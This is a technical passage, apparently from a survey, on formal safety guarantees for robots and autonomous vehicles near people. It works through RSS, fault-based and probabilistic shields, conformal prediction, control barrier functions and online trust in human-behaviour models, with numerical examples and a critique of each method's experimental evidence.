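Mobileye still bases its driving policy on RSS and aims for that policy to cause no accidents. In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within set conditions without a person ready to take over. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* describes the audit as an assessment of the company's safety governance against an EU regulation, so the recommendation is not evidence that the assumptions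 in RSS fit real drivers. The company has vehicles on public roads, and Mobileye (2026) claims more than 60% of the valid permits for Level 4 testing in Germany.

Researchers disagree about whether RSS is too cautious or not cautious enough. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenes for testing, describes the RSS safe distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with shorter ones based on physical limits. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the criticism that the assumptions about other road users may be too simple for mixed traffic. Both can be right, since a distance may be longer than needed when the other driver brakes normally and still too short when that driver does something the model leaves out.

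### Safety modulo fault

RSS defines what a careful car does in each type of traffic situation, so each new type needs new definitions. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, consider this impractical for robots in open surroundings. Their method needs only a description of what people do to prevent an accident. They call the resulting guarantee "safety modulo fault", meaning safety as long as the person acts as the model assumes.

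In the model, a robot and a person take turns in small time steps. The person may be driving a car, as in all of the paper's experiments. They have goals the robot doesn't know, and plan for the worst among the robot actions they expect. The model makes three assumptions about them:

1. **Avoidance.** The person ranks a collision below every other outcome. If they have a plan that avoids one whatever the expected robot actions, they follow such a plan.
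2. **Expectation.** The robot has one backup action, such as gradual braking in a straight line, and the person always allows for the possibility that it will take it.
3. **Backup.** If the person has no plan that guarantees safety, they take some action from a known backup set, such as braking at a certain rate or harder while steering within certain limits.

The person may therefore speed up, cut in front of the robot or race it to a junction, as long as a safe way out remains. The backup set limits their actions only when no safe way out remains, so this assumption is much weaker than assuming that people always drive gently.

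A designer who is unsure what belongs in the backup set can add gentler braking to it, but this makes the shield stricter. The robot's expected actions are the ones the designer relies on the person to foresee. Including fewer of them makes the assumption safer, and the proof needs only one.

### The recoverability check

The shield accepts any policy, including one that ignores people. Before each robot action it checks whether the resulting state is recoverable, meaning that the robot and the person could still both come to a safe stop using only their backup actions:

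1. The shield computes the state that the proposed action would produce. This state is the starting set.
2. It computes every state that could follow if the person takes any action in the backup set and the robot brakes.
3. If any state in the set is a collision, the check fails.
4. The shield repeats steps 2 and 3 on the new set, for a fixed number of time steps.
5. The check succeeds only if both parties are at rest in every state that remains at the end.

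If the check succeeds, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes its backup action.

Exact sets would take too long to compute, so Inala and colleagues use larger ones, made up of a range each for a vehicle's position, speed and heading. At every step, the range of positions grows in both directions along each axis by the distance the vehicle would cover at top speed, whichever way it is facing. This is crude, but it errs only towards caution, by including positions the vehicle could not reach.

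In a simplified example, a person drives towards a crossing at 10 m/s, and the robot needs 3 seconds to get across. If the person might accelerate at 2 m/s², they could cover 39 m in that time, so a worst-case shield makes the robot wait unless they are at least 39 m away. Now suppose the backup set contains all braking at 3 m/s² or harder. The person can stop within 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 m, so the shield lets the robot go when they are 20 m away.

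At 20 m, a driver who takes a second to react has 10 m left and must brake at 5 m/s². If they take a second and a half, they have 5 m left and must brake at 10 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage. RSS has a parameter for response time, but this model does not. Inala and colleagues allow backup sets that change over time, which a designer could probably use to build in a delay.

### What the theorem proves

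By the theorem, a robot with this shield never collides with a person who satisfies the three assumptions, provided that both start at rest in a safe position and the computed sets include every reachable state. The proof goes through the robot's and the person's turns one by one, and each case relies on a different assumption.

| Situation | Why no collision follows | What carries the step |
|---|---|---|
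| The person has a safe plan | They follow it | Avoidance |
| The robot then takes its backup action | The person's plan already allowed for it | Expectation |
| The robot instead takes the proposed action | The check found the new state recoverable | Computed sets large enough |
| The person has no safe plan, but the state is recoverable | They take a backup action, and the check covered all of these | Backup |

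These cases cover every possibility. After each turn, the person either has a safe plan or is in a recoverable state, so the same argument applies to the next turn.

"Reasonable care" is a strong assumption here, because the person must both want to avoid an accident and know whether a safe plan exists. Even a well-meaning driver, if distracted, may misjudge the robot's speed, believe they can still get through, keep accelerating and leave the backup set at the one moment when the proof depends on their staying in it. Inala and colleagues show that the person need not plan perfectly in other respects. For example, the person may choose among safe plans at random, but must never choose a plan that could end in a collision when the robot does what they expect.

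The model's definition of a safe ending is also stricter than Thumm and Althoff's, which counts any robot arm at rest as safe. Here the robot and the person must both come to rest without touching, so the robot may not stop where a person cannot avoid it. The backup action therefore can't always be braking, because a car that stops in its lane on a highway endangers the people behind it.

### Simulated and real people

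Inala and colleagues tested the shield in a simulator on three tasks in which the robot and the person competed for the same space. The two had to merge from two lanes into one, cross an intersection from different directions, or pass each other while the robot turned left across the person's path.

The experiment compared three robot controllers. The first drove straight for its goal and ignored people. The second was the same controller with the shield added. The third was a hand-built planner that predicted the person's position by assuming constant velocity and had a large penalty for collisions. In the shield, the robot's backup action was braking at 1 unit of acceleration without steering. The person's backup set consisted of braking at 0.5 to 1 unit while steering up to 18 degrees either way.

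The simulated people followed a standard pedestrian model, in which imaginary forces pull each person toward their goal and push them away from obstacles and the robot. Across 100 simulations, the reckless controller had a very high rate of unsafe runs, the planner had a lower rate, and the shielded controller had no unsafe runs. The shielded controller took only slightly longer than the reckless one and was much faster than the planner.

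Eighteen people then drove the other car with the arrow keys. Inala and colleagues asked them to put safety first but to drive aggressively and try to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded robot was still much faster than the planner, but it was no longer always safe and was somewhat less safe than the planner. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Inala and colleagues describe the shield as "almost as safe as" the planner, but they claim in the heading for these results in the full paper that the method ensures safety for real humans.

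They attribute this to having set the shield's parameters aggressively. They chose the backup actions to let the robot drive as boldly as possible while remaining safe with the simulated people, then used the same values with real people. They believe more cautious values, tuned on data from real drivers, would ensure safety. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The tuning also weakens the result with simulated people, because the parameters were chosen to give a perfect record, so a perfect record was to be expected. Even without the tuning, 100 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3% per run. The equations for the simulated people also made them avoid collisions, so their behavior is poor evidence that real people avoid robots.

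We learn more from the experiment with real people, because the assumptions failed there. If the implementation was correct, the theorem rules out a collision with anybody who satisfies all three assumptions, so in each unsafe run the person must have broken at least one. We cannot tell why from this experiment. People may have braked more gently than the backup set allowed, which better parameters would fix. They may have braked too late because a keyboard and a screen gave them a poor sense of speed, in which case there might be fewer collisions with real cars. Or they may have taken chances because they were racing and nobody could get hurt, in which case we can learn little from the results about behaviour on a road. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters would have to record, for each collision, when the person last had a safe plan and what they did after that.

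Two further tests with simulated people changed the robot's backup action. In one, the robot pulled over to the side of a highway instead of stopping in its lane. It had no unsafe runs and was again much faster than the planner. In the other, the robot had to drive through an intersection before braking. It never stopped inside the intersection, as it sometimes did with the original shield, but its journeys were slightly longer. A designer can therefore change what counts as a safe stop without changing the rest of the method, but tests with simulated people don't show whether real people would anticipate the new manoeuvres.

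### Who carries the risk

One objection to guarantees stated in terms of fault is that they move the risk from the robot's maker to the people around it. If a driver brakes later than the model assumes and the cars collide, the theorem remains true because the driver broke its assumption, but the driver and others may still be hurt.

Inala and colleagues anticipate the complaint about blame. They use "fault" only to mean that a case falls outside the model, not that the driver is responsible for an accident, and they make the designer responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers satisfy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do assign responsibility, but their fifth rule requires a car to avoid an accident that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. They also want the car to be cautious enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. In both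 methods' favour, worst-case shields also fail to cover some people, including careful people who happen to run.

These replies deal with blame better than with the distribution of risk. Suppose two makers build robots that meet cars travelling at 10 m/s. One assumes that drivers brake at 2 m/s² or harder, so its robot needs a gap of 25 m. The other assumes 4 m/s² or harder, so its robot needs only 12.5 m and gets through crossings sooner. Both makers can prove the same theorem, but the second maker's guarantee does not cover drivers who brake at 3 m/s², and those drivers were not consulted. Proving the theorem does not establish which value is acceptable, and a maker who chooses the value alone has a commercial reason to pick the second. This is a strong argument for leaving the numbers to regulators, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose.

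Regulators would be deciding a social question as well as a technical one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as a set of obligations and permissions, and observes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. Responsibility for a crash also depends on the standard used to judge it. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assesses responsibility by replaying a dangerous encounter with a reference driver model in place of the vehicle under test. It uses three such models, including RSS, to test whether the result depends on the choice of model.

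Some people cannot take the care these models assume. A small child doesn't know that a delivery robot may brake, and a patient with dementia may walk into its path while looking at it. A designer can account for them by adding "keeps walking" to the backup set, but this brings back the worst-case model and the space it needs. The assumption of care therefore suits trained drivers on a road better than people in a hospital corridor. A vehicle that meets both drivers and pedestrians could assume that other drivers take care, and assume only a maximum speed for pedestrians. It would then have to slow down wherever a child might be nearby.

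## Learning a model of the person and bounding its error

Hospital staff could film the corridor for a few months and count how often visitors hurry, stop or step onto the track. A shield built from these counts can weight each move by how often it happens. The designer no longer has to choose between treating every visitor as a possible runner, which kept the robot in its bay, and leaving running out of the model, which voids the guarantee for anyone who runs. The designer also doesn't have to assume that people take care, because the counts include careless visitors.

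The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends using probabilities to model sensors that fail occasionally, because a model in which they never fail is too optimistic and one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. However, frequencies in a limited sample differ from the true probabilities, so a guarantee based on data has to allow for that error.

### From counts to a shield

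In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) built a shield from counts. Their learned agent moves around a graph, such as a factory floor plan, among other agents it does not control. They observed these other agents in small training environments and counted how often each took each edge. They kept separate counts for different zones, such as "near" and "far", assuming that the others react to the learned agent's zone, not its exact position. Dividing each count by the total for its zone gives the probabilities of an MDP. In the earlier hospital corridor example, if visitors moved closer in 40 of 200 recorded time steps, the estimated probability would be 0.2, the value used there.

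This shield compares each action with the safest one available. Let m(a) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve after action a, and let m* be the smallest of these values in the current state. The shield permits a if

δ · m(a) ≤ m*,

where the designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain. At δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The agent always has at least one permitted action under this rule. But when some action carries no risk at all, m* is zero, and any δ above zero then forbids every risky action. The corridor robot can always wait in its bay, so this shield would never let it take the 0.008 risk of crossing that a fixed threshold of 1% allows.

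Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the game Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. The shielded agents had fewer safety violations and learned from far fewer episodes. For the amount of data needed, the paper refers to Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that about 740 observations are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The shield then uses the estimate as if it were exact. If visitors moved closer with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2, the risk of crossing would be about 1.6% instead of the computed 0.8%, and a shield with a 1% threshold would still let the robot cross.

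### Small risks that add up

Even with exact probabilities, a shield that checks each action separately can let the agent exceed the total risk allowed, as in the earlier four-step example. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers two alternatives for that example. The first always forbids the risky action, but in other models that rule would block every action even though safe policies exist. The second tracks the risks the agent has already taken and permits the risky action only once, but according to the survey, such shields are hard to compute and restrict an agent because of past risks that did no harm. The survey therefore keeps the separate check on each action and acknowledges its flaw.

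The objection about past risks is weak if the limit applies to the whole run. Two independent actions with an 8% risk each have a combined risk of about 15%, which was already over the limit before the first action turned out well. A shield that enforces a limit for the whole run therefore has to track how much of that limit the agent has used.

### An interval for each probability

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses both estimation error and the accumulation of risk. It starts by replacing each estimated probability with a Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose a move occurred k times in N observations, and the designer accepts a probability τ that the interval misses the true value. The upper end is the move probability at which k or fewer occurrences would have a chance of τ/2, and the lower end is the one at which k or more would have that chance. For 40 approaches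 in 200 observations and τ = 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.26.

If the observers never saw the move, the lower end is 0. The upper end U satisfies (1 − U)ᴺ = τ/2, so

U = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

Suppose nobody lunged towards the track in 1,000 observations. The upper bound on the probability of a lunge, at 95% confidence, is then 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.37% per step. If a visitor spends 50 steps near the robot and could lunge at any of them, the bound on the probability of at least one lunge is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)⁵⁰, or about 17%. The true risk may be zero, but 1,000 observations are too few to rule out a risk that high.

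| Observations without a lunge | Upper bound per step | Upper bound over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% | 0.18% |

A one-sided interval, which uses the whole 5% for the upper end, would lower the bound for 1,000 observations only to 0.30%. The bounds are looser in a full model because all the intervals have to be right. If the model has ψ unknown probabilities, the chance that at least one interval is wrong can be as high as ψ·τ. With 100 unknown probabilities, the designer needs τ = 0.0005 for an overall confidence of 95%, which raises the bound for 1,000 observations to 0.83% per step and 34% over 50 steps.

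No amount of data can prove that a move is impossible. The paper describes a common workaround, assuming that every possible move has at least some minimum probability. If this minimum is 1% and the lower bounds for the observed moves add up to 99.2%, at most 0.8% is left, which rules out any unobserved move. This assumption is dangerous when modeling people, who may stumble once in 10,000 steps. A shield that relies on it treats stumbling as impossible, and containment then fails just as it does when a worst-case model leaves out a move.

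### An opponent who picks the probabilities

With an interval for each probability, the MDP becomes a robust MDP, which has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state for every state s and action a. Each time the agent acts, an imaginary adversary picks one distribution from the set, and the guarantee must hold for every choice. The adversary can make dangerous moves as likely as the data allow, but it cannot choose the person's next move, as the opponent in the earlier corridor game could.

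The shield first computes a worst-case value β(s) for every state, which bounds the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as it can. In an unsafe state β(s) = 1. In every other state it must satisfy

β(s) ≥ minₐ max_μ Σ μ(s′) · β(s′),

where μ ranges over the distributions in 𝒫(s, a) and the sum runs over the next states s′. The computation starts from the unsafe states and applies this rule repeatedly.

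In the corridor, the robot is in its bay and the person is at distance 3, so a violation requires three approaches in a row. With the interval from 200 observations, the adversary sets the probability of an approach to 0.26 at each step, which gives a risk of about 1.8%. A robust shield with a limit of 1% therefore makes the robot wait, while a shield based on the estimate of 0.2 lets it cross. With 2,000 approaches in 10,000 observations, the interval narrows to [0.192, 0.208], the worst-case risk falls to 0.9%, and the robot may cross under the robust shield too.

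### The violation budget

To limit the total, the shield gives the agent a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation still allowed in the rest of the run. The budget starts at the limit p that the designer set. When the agent proposes an action, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to each possible next state. If the current budget is y, the shield accepts the proposal only if

max_μ Σ μ(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y.

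No state may have a budget below its worst-case value β(s′), so an unsafe state always has a budget of 1. The agent may choose at random between actions, and the rule then applies to the average over its choices.

Suppose the hospital allows a 1% chance of a violation in a day. The robot makes one crossing with a worst-case risk of 0.009 while the person is at distance 3. Treated as a single step, this crossing must satisfy 0.009 × 1 + 0.991 × v ≤ 0.01, which leaves an allowed risk v of about 0.001 for the rest of the day. A second crossing of this kind would exceed that limit unless the robot took it with a probability of at most about 11%. The robot can still cross when the visitor is at the door, because that carries no risk in the model.

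Soundness follows from the budget rule. The budget cannot rise on average from one step to the next, whatever distributions the adversary picks. It begins at p and equals 1 in every run that reaches an unsafe state, so at most a fraction p of runs can reach one. The agent always has a permitted way to continue, because every budget is at least as large as the smallest risk the agent can guarantee.

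The theorem for a model learned from data bounds the violation probability of every policy that follows the shield by p, provided the true probabilities lie in the computed sets. This condition holds with the confidence chosen for the intervals, so the guarantee does too. The paper also proves a converse. Under mild conditions, the shield admits every policy that is safe against all adversaries, up to a small loss of reward from approximation, so it is hardly stricter than necessary given the data.

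### Simulated tests and real people

The experiments used two variants of each of three simulated environments, in which an agent managed a buffer of streaming data, moved around a grid with bombs, or played Pac-Man. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, and chose the intervals to give an overall confidence of 95%. They compared the robust shield with one that used the true probabilities and one that used estimates as if they were exact.

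The robust shields met the required probability of a safe run in every environment where there was enough data to compute them. With few samples, the sets were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the specification. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields allowed higher rewards and approached the results of the shield built with the true probabilities. The shields built on point estimates often allowed high rewards but frequently fell short of the required probability of a safe run at small and moderate sample sizes.

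These failures are the most informative result because they show that the error in the estimates matters in practice. The successes add little to the theorem because the researchers ran only 15 episodes per evaluation and repeated each configuration with three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of about 6%, more than the 5% that the specification for standard Pac-Man allows.

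The experiments involved no people. The closest thing to a person was the ghost in Pac-Man, which moves towards the player with probability 0.4 and otherwise moves at random. The safety model for Pac-Man has 4,624 states, so collecting 1,000 samples per state would require 4.6 million observations for each action. A simulator can put the ghost into any situation as often as the researchers like, but hospital staff can only record the situations that visitors happen to create, and dangerous ones are rare.

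The method also requires a person's behaviour to be stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, and to depend only on the state in the model. This requirement comes from the statistics, because a Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that all N observations come from the same fixed probability. The shield itself tolerates behaviour that changes within its intervals, since the adversary can pick different probabilities at every step.

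Suppose half the visitors never approach the track and the other half do so with probability 0.4 at each step. The pooled data show an average of 0.2, and 10,000 observations give a narrow interval around it. But the risk of crossing in front of a random visitor is 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.032, four times the 0.2³ = 0.008 estimated from the average. More recordings would only narrow the interval around 0.2. The designer could widen the interval to include 0.4, but the worst-case risk would then be at least 0.064, and the robot would have to wait even for visitors who never approach. The same problem arises when people behave differently because the robot is there.

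### Continuous motion and a learned model

Counting also requires a finite list of states, whereas bodies and vehicles move continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the counts with Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the agent took the action and a trusted backup controller then took over. It computes an ellipsoid around each predicted state, large enough to contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one also lies in a region where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely.

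This shield divides its total allowed risk among the steps of a run in advance. For a simulated hopping robot, each step is allowed a failure probability of at most 0.0001, so a run of 1,000 steps has a total risk of at most 10%. The method had no violations at the end of training in any of ten simulated control tasks, but violations occurred early in training, before the model had learned to estimate its uncertainty. For the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot collected its full reward for staying upright but did not use its learned policy.

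The tasks did not involve people, and the guarantee requires the prediction errors to be roughly bell-shaped. A bell curve is a poor description of a visitor who is about to pass the robot on either the left or the right. When fitted to both possibilities, it peaks in the middle, where the robot is and where the visitor is least likely to go.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around predictions without assuming anything about the distribution of their errors. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. The designer needs a calibration set of recorded cases that were not used to train the predictor, and measures how far each prediction was from what happened.

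Suppose the robot predicts where a visitor will be one second later, and in nine recorded encounters the errors in metres, in ascending order, were

0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90.

To be right at least 80% of the time, the designer computes (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 and uses the eighth-smallest error, 0.60 m, as the margin. In the next encounter, the robot draws a circle of that radius around the predicted position. The circle contains the visitor with probability at least 80%.

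The reasoning uses only ranks. The new encounter brings the number of errors to ten, and if nothing distinguishes its error from the rest, it is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. In eight of these ten ranks, it is no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration error. In general, with n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the calibration error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 95%, the designer needs at least 19 calibration errors, because with fewer the required rank is higher than n.

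The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case is called exchangeability. Formally, every ordering of the n + 1 cases must be equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, but successive positions of one walking visitor generally are not, because each depends on the one before. Recordings from quiet mornings are also not exchangeable with a new encounter during evening visiting hours, so the 80% may be wrong for that encounter however good the predictor is.

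### Controlling the expected loss

Conformal prediction counts every miss equally, but a robot that misjudges a position by 1 cm is much safer than one that misjudges it by half a metre. Conformal risk control limits the average of a loss that the designer defines. The loss must have a known maximum B and must never increase as the margin λ grows. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

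where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss in calibration case i and α is the highest average loss the designer accepts. The extra B stands for the new case, whose loss nobody knows yet, and assumes the worst about it. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss in the new case is at most α.

For the nine errors above, let the loss be the distance by which an error exceeds the margin, and suppose no error can be larger than 1 m, so that B = 1. The designer accepts an average excess of 0.15 m. With a margin of 0.4 m, two errors exceed the margin by 0.2 m and 0.5 m, and the formula gives (0.7 + 1)/10 = 0.17, which is too high. With a margin of 0.5 m, the formula gives (0.1 + 0.4 + 1)/10 = 0.15, so the method chooses this margin. The bound applies to the average excess, and a single excess can be much larger than 0.15 m.

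### Control barrier functions

A margin on a prediction does not yet tell the robot how to move. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use it to tighten a safety rule from control theory. A control barrier function h assigns a number to every joint state x of the robot and the people. The number is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. The robot must choose its movements so that

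dh/dt + K(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and K is an increasing function with K(0) = 0. The nearer the state is to the boundary of the safe region, the more slowly h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe region and always obeys the rule therefore stays there. A safety filter built on this rule takes the movement the robot intended and replaces it with the closest one that satisfies the condition.

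Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a person. Gonzales and colleagues use h = d² − 1² and K(h) = h, where d is the distance between the two. At 3 m, h is 8. If the robot and person approach each other head-on at a closing speed c, h changes at a rate of −2 × 3 × c = −6c, and the condition −6c + 8 ≥ 0 allows a closing speed of up to 1.33 m/s. The limit falls to 0.42 m/s at 1.5 m and to zero at 1 m.

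The closing speed includes the person's own speed, which the robot has to predict. If the person 3 m away walks towards the robot 0.5 m/s faster than predicted, the left side of the condition is 3 units lower than the robot calculated. Requiring the left side to be at least λ = 3 instead of 0 covers this error and reduces the permitted closing speed to 0.83 m/s. Gonzales and colleagues choose λ with conformal risk control, where the loss is the amount by which the prediction error in the condition exceeds λ.

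### What the theorem guarantees

Moments in an encounter between a robot and a person are not exchangeable, so Gonzales and colleagues use a version of conformal risk control that gives more weight to recent data. This version bounds the expected loss by α + β, where β measures how far the data are from being exchangeable. They acknowledge that β is hard to compute in practice, but expect it to be small if behaviour changes gradually.

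Markov's inequality turns the bound on the average into a bound on a probability. A nonnegative quantity that averages at most α + β exceeds (α + β)/γ with probability at most γ, so the theorem adds a further margin ε = (α + β)/γ. If the current state is safe and the robot's movement satisfies the predicted condition with a margin of λ + ε, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − γ.

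The theorem covers only one time step, which lasted 0.1 s in the experiments. It also requires a large extra margin, ε. With the experiments' value of α = 0.01, a 99% guarantee means γ = 0.01, so ε is at least 1 even if β is zero. The online algorithm, as the paper describes it, subtracts only λ, which it takes from a neural network that estimates the right margin for the current situation. The theorem does not cover the network's errors. The experiments therefore test a method based on the theorem, but the theorem does not guarantee their results.

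### Collisions in simulated crowds

Gonzales and colleagues first simulated 100 head-on encounters, in which a person randomly passed the robot on the left or the right. They then simulated five crowd scenarios, with 100 runs each, using a model of pedestrians trained on recordings of real ones. In both sets of simulations, they compared their adaptive margin with a plain barrier function that ignores prediction error and with a fixed margin calculated in advance. In the crowds, they also compared it with a planner that samples many possible movements and has no formal guarantee.

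| Method | Collisions, head-on | Goal reached, head-on | Collisions, crowd | Goal reached, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adaptive margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |
| Sampling planner | not tested | not tested | 34.4% | 77.6% |

The comparison is good evidence that a robot should allow for errors in its predictions, and that a margin suited to the situation hinders it less than one fixed in advance. In the crowds, the adaptive margin prevented more than 90% of the collisions that occurred without a margin, and the robot still reached its goal in most runs. But a collision in 3% of crossings would still be too many for a hospital robot.

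The robot also broke the safety condition at a high rate, 15% in the head-on encounters and 53.2% in the crowds with the adaptive margin. Gonzales and colleagues say the robot did not exactly meet the specified 99% guarantee because of errors in the network that estimates the margin. They conclude that they cannot fully guarantee safety in practice.

They also expect the method to work less well if people behave differently than they did in the data. The new filter may itself cause such a difference, because the calibration data came from a robot with another controller. A robot that keeps a larger distance encounters different situations than the ones where the designers measured its errors. The pedestrian recordings included no robot.

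### What "95%" refers to

A designer who compares these methods may find "95%" attached to all of them, but it is a probability of different things.

| Method | What is at least 95% likely | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Robust shield, confidence | All intervals computed from the data contain the true probabilities | Fixed probabilities in each modelled state |
| Robust shield, safety threshold | A whole run has no violation | The intervals are correct |
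| Recovery-based shield | A run of a given length has no violation | The learned model judges its own uncertainty correctly |
| Conformal prediction | The region drawn for the next case contains the true outcome | Exchangeable cases |
| Barrier function with conformal margin | The next time step is safe | A safe current state and a known bound on the expected loss |

Conformal risk control on its own has no row in the table because it bounds an average loss and not a probability.

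The designer has to combine the robust shield's two percentages. With 95% confidence in the intervals and a 1% limit on violations, the overall chance of a violation could be nearly 6%, because nothing limits the risk if an interval is wrong. Most of that risk comes from the confidence level, which is fairly easy to raise. If a move has never been observed, doubling the number of observations is enough to raise the confidence from 95% to 99.9% without loosening the bound on the move's probability.

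A guarantee for one time step is much weaker than a guarantee of the same percentage for a whole run. The simulated encounters lasted 80 steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all 80 are safe is only 45%. Without independence, the theorem guarantees only that this chance is at least 20%. For 99% safety over the whole encounter, the designer would need about 99.99% per step, and by the formula for ε the extra margin would then be about 80 times larger.

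The coverage that conformal prediction guarantees is an average over the whole population. If 5% of visitors are children, a method with 95% coverage could be right about all the adults and wrong about all the children, who are least able to look after themselves. A hospital that wants 95% coverage for children has to calibrate on recordings of children and recognise when a child is present.

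## Checking during operation whether the person still fits the model

In the earlier example of the hospital robot, half the visitors never approached the track and the other half often did. More recordings of past visitors could not show which kind the robot was about to meet, but watching the visitor for a few seconds might. The robot can therefore rely on a simple model of people while the visitor's movements fit it, and become more cautious when they stop fitting.

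This approach limits caution to when it is needed, since most people usually walk straight to where they are going. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* that a robot has too little data on one person to refit its model to them closely without overfitting, which means mistaking chance movements for a pattern. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) note in *ModelPlex* that simple models are also easier to verify and fast enough for real-time decisions.

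### A number for how far to trust the model

Fisac and colleagues assume that a person in state x chooses action u with probability

P(u | x; β) = exp(β·Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β·Q(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over all actions u′ the person could take. Q scores how good an action is for the person. In the paper's main example, the person wants to reach a known place, and Q is minus the length of the shortest route there that begins with that action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best-scored action.

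Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model explains a person at the moment, whereas cognitive scientists usually read it as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but if the robot's model doesn't include the spill, the detour fits the model poorly and the robot's predictions deserve less trust.

The robot holds a belief b(β), a probability for each candidate value, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action:

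b′(β) = P(u | x; β)·b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′)·b(β′),

where the sum runs over the candidate values β′. About ten candidates were enough in the paper's tests.

Suppose the corridor robot's model assumes that a visitor is heading back to the door. The model scores stepping away from the track as 0, standing still as −1 and stepping closer as −2. The robot considers only β = 2, at which it relies on the model, and β = 0, at which it doesn't.

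| Visitor's move | Score | Probability at β = 2 | Probability at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps away | 0 | 0.867 | 0.333 |
| Stands still | −1 | 0.117 | 0.333 |
| Steps closer | −2 | 0.016 | 0.333 |

The robot starts with a probability of 0.9 on β = 2, and the visitor steps closer. The probability of β = 2 falls to 0.9 × 0.016 divided by (0.9 × 0.016 + 0.1 × 0.333), or about 0.30. A second step closer reduces it to about 0.02. The robot's prediction for the next move spreads out as the probability of a step closer rises from about 5% at the start to 24% after the first step and 33% after the second.

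Trust returns more slowly than it falls. The visitor would have to step away seven times in a row to bring it back above 0.9. How fast it falls depends on earlier behaviour. If a long run of behaviour that fit the model had raised trust to 0.9999, three steps closer would lower it only to about one half. Fisac and colleagues counter this by letting the belief drift slowly back towards equal weights, so that old observations count for less.

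Reacting quickly also causes false alarms. Even a visitor who fits the model perfectly steps closer about once in 63 moves, and one such step cuts a trust of 0.9 to 0.30. If the robot reacted only after two such steps in a row, false alarms would be rare, but it would notice a real departure from the model one move later.

### What distrust leaves out

When trust in the model reaches zero, the robot predicts that the person will move at random, which is a much less cautious assumption than the worst case. If each step has three equally likely moves, a visitor five steps away has a 0.4% chance of reaching the robot in five moves. A robot that accepts a 1% risk could ignore this possibility, even though a visitor who has decided to come over will reach it in five moves.

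Lowering trust in the model also can't add an action that the model lacks, because it only changes the weights on the listed moves. If every listed move covers one cell, the predictions will not include a visitor running two cells per step, whatever the value of β. The robot still needs a list that contains the moves the person makes.

Errors in the model can also look like harmless noise. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used β to detect when a robot arm had no good explanation for what a person wanted from it. They warn that a wrong explanation may fit the person's input fairly well, so that the robot treats the mismatch as slight imprecision. This happens more often with a richer set of explanations, and only more input from the person resolves it. A robot that considers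 twenty possible destinations for a visitor will find one that fits almost any path, at least for the first few steps.

### A quadcopter and 48 recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues tested their method with a simulated quadcopter that shared a room with a walking person. The planner combined the predictions of the person's movement with a proven bound on how far the quadcopter could stray from its planned path, and rejected any point on the path where the probability of a collision exceeded 1%.

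This limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over the whole path can be higher. According to the paper, its estimate tends to be optimistic, and the method relies on constant replanning to correct it.

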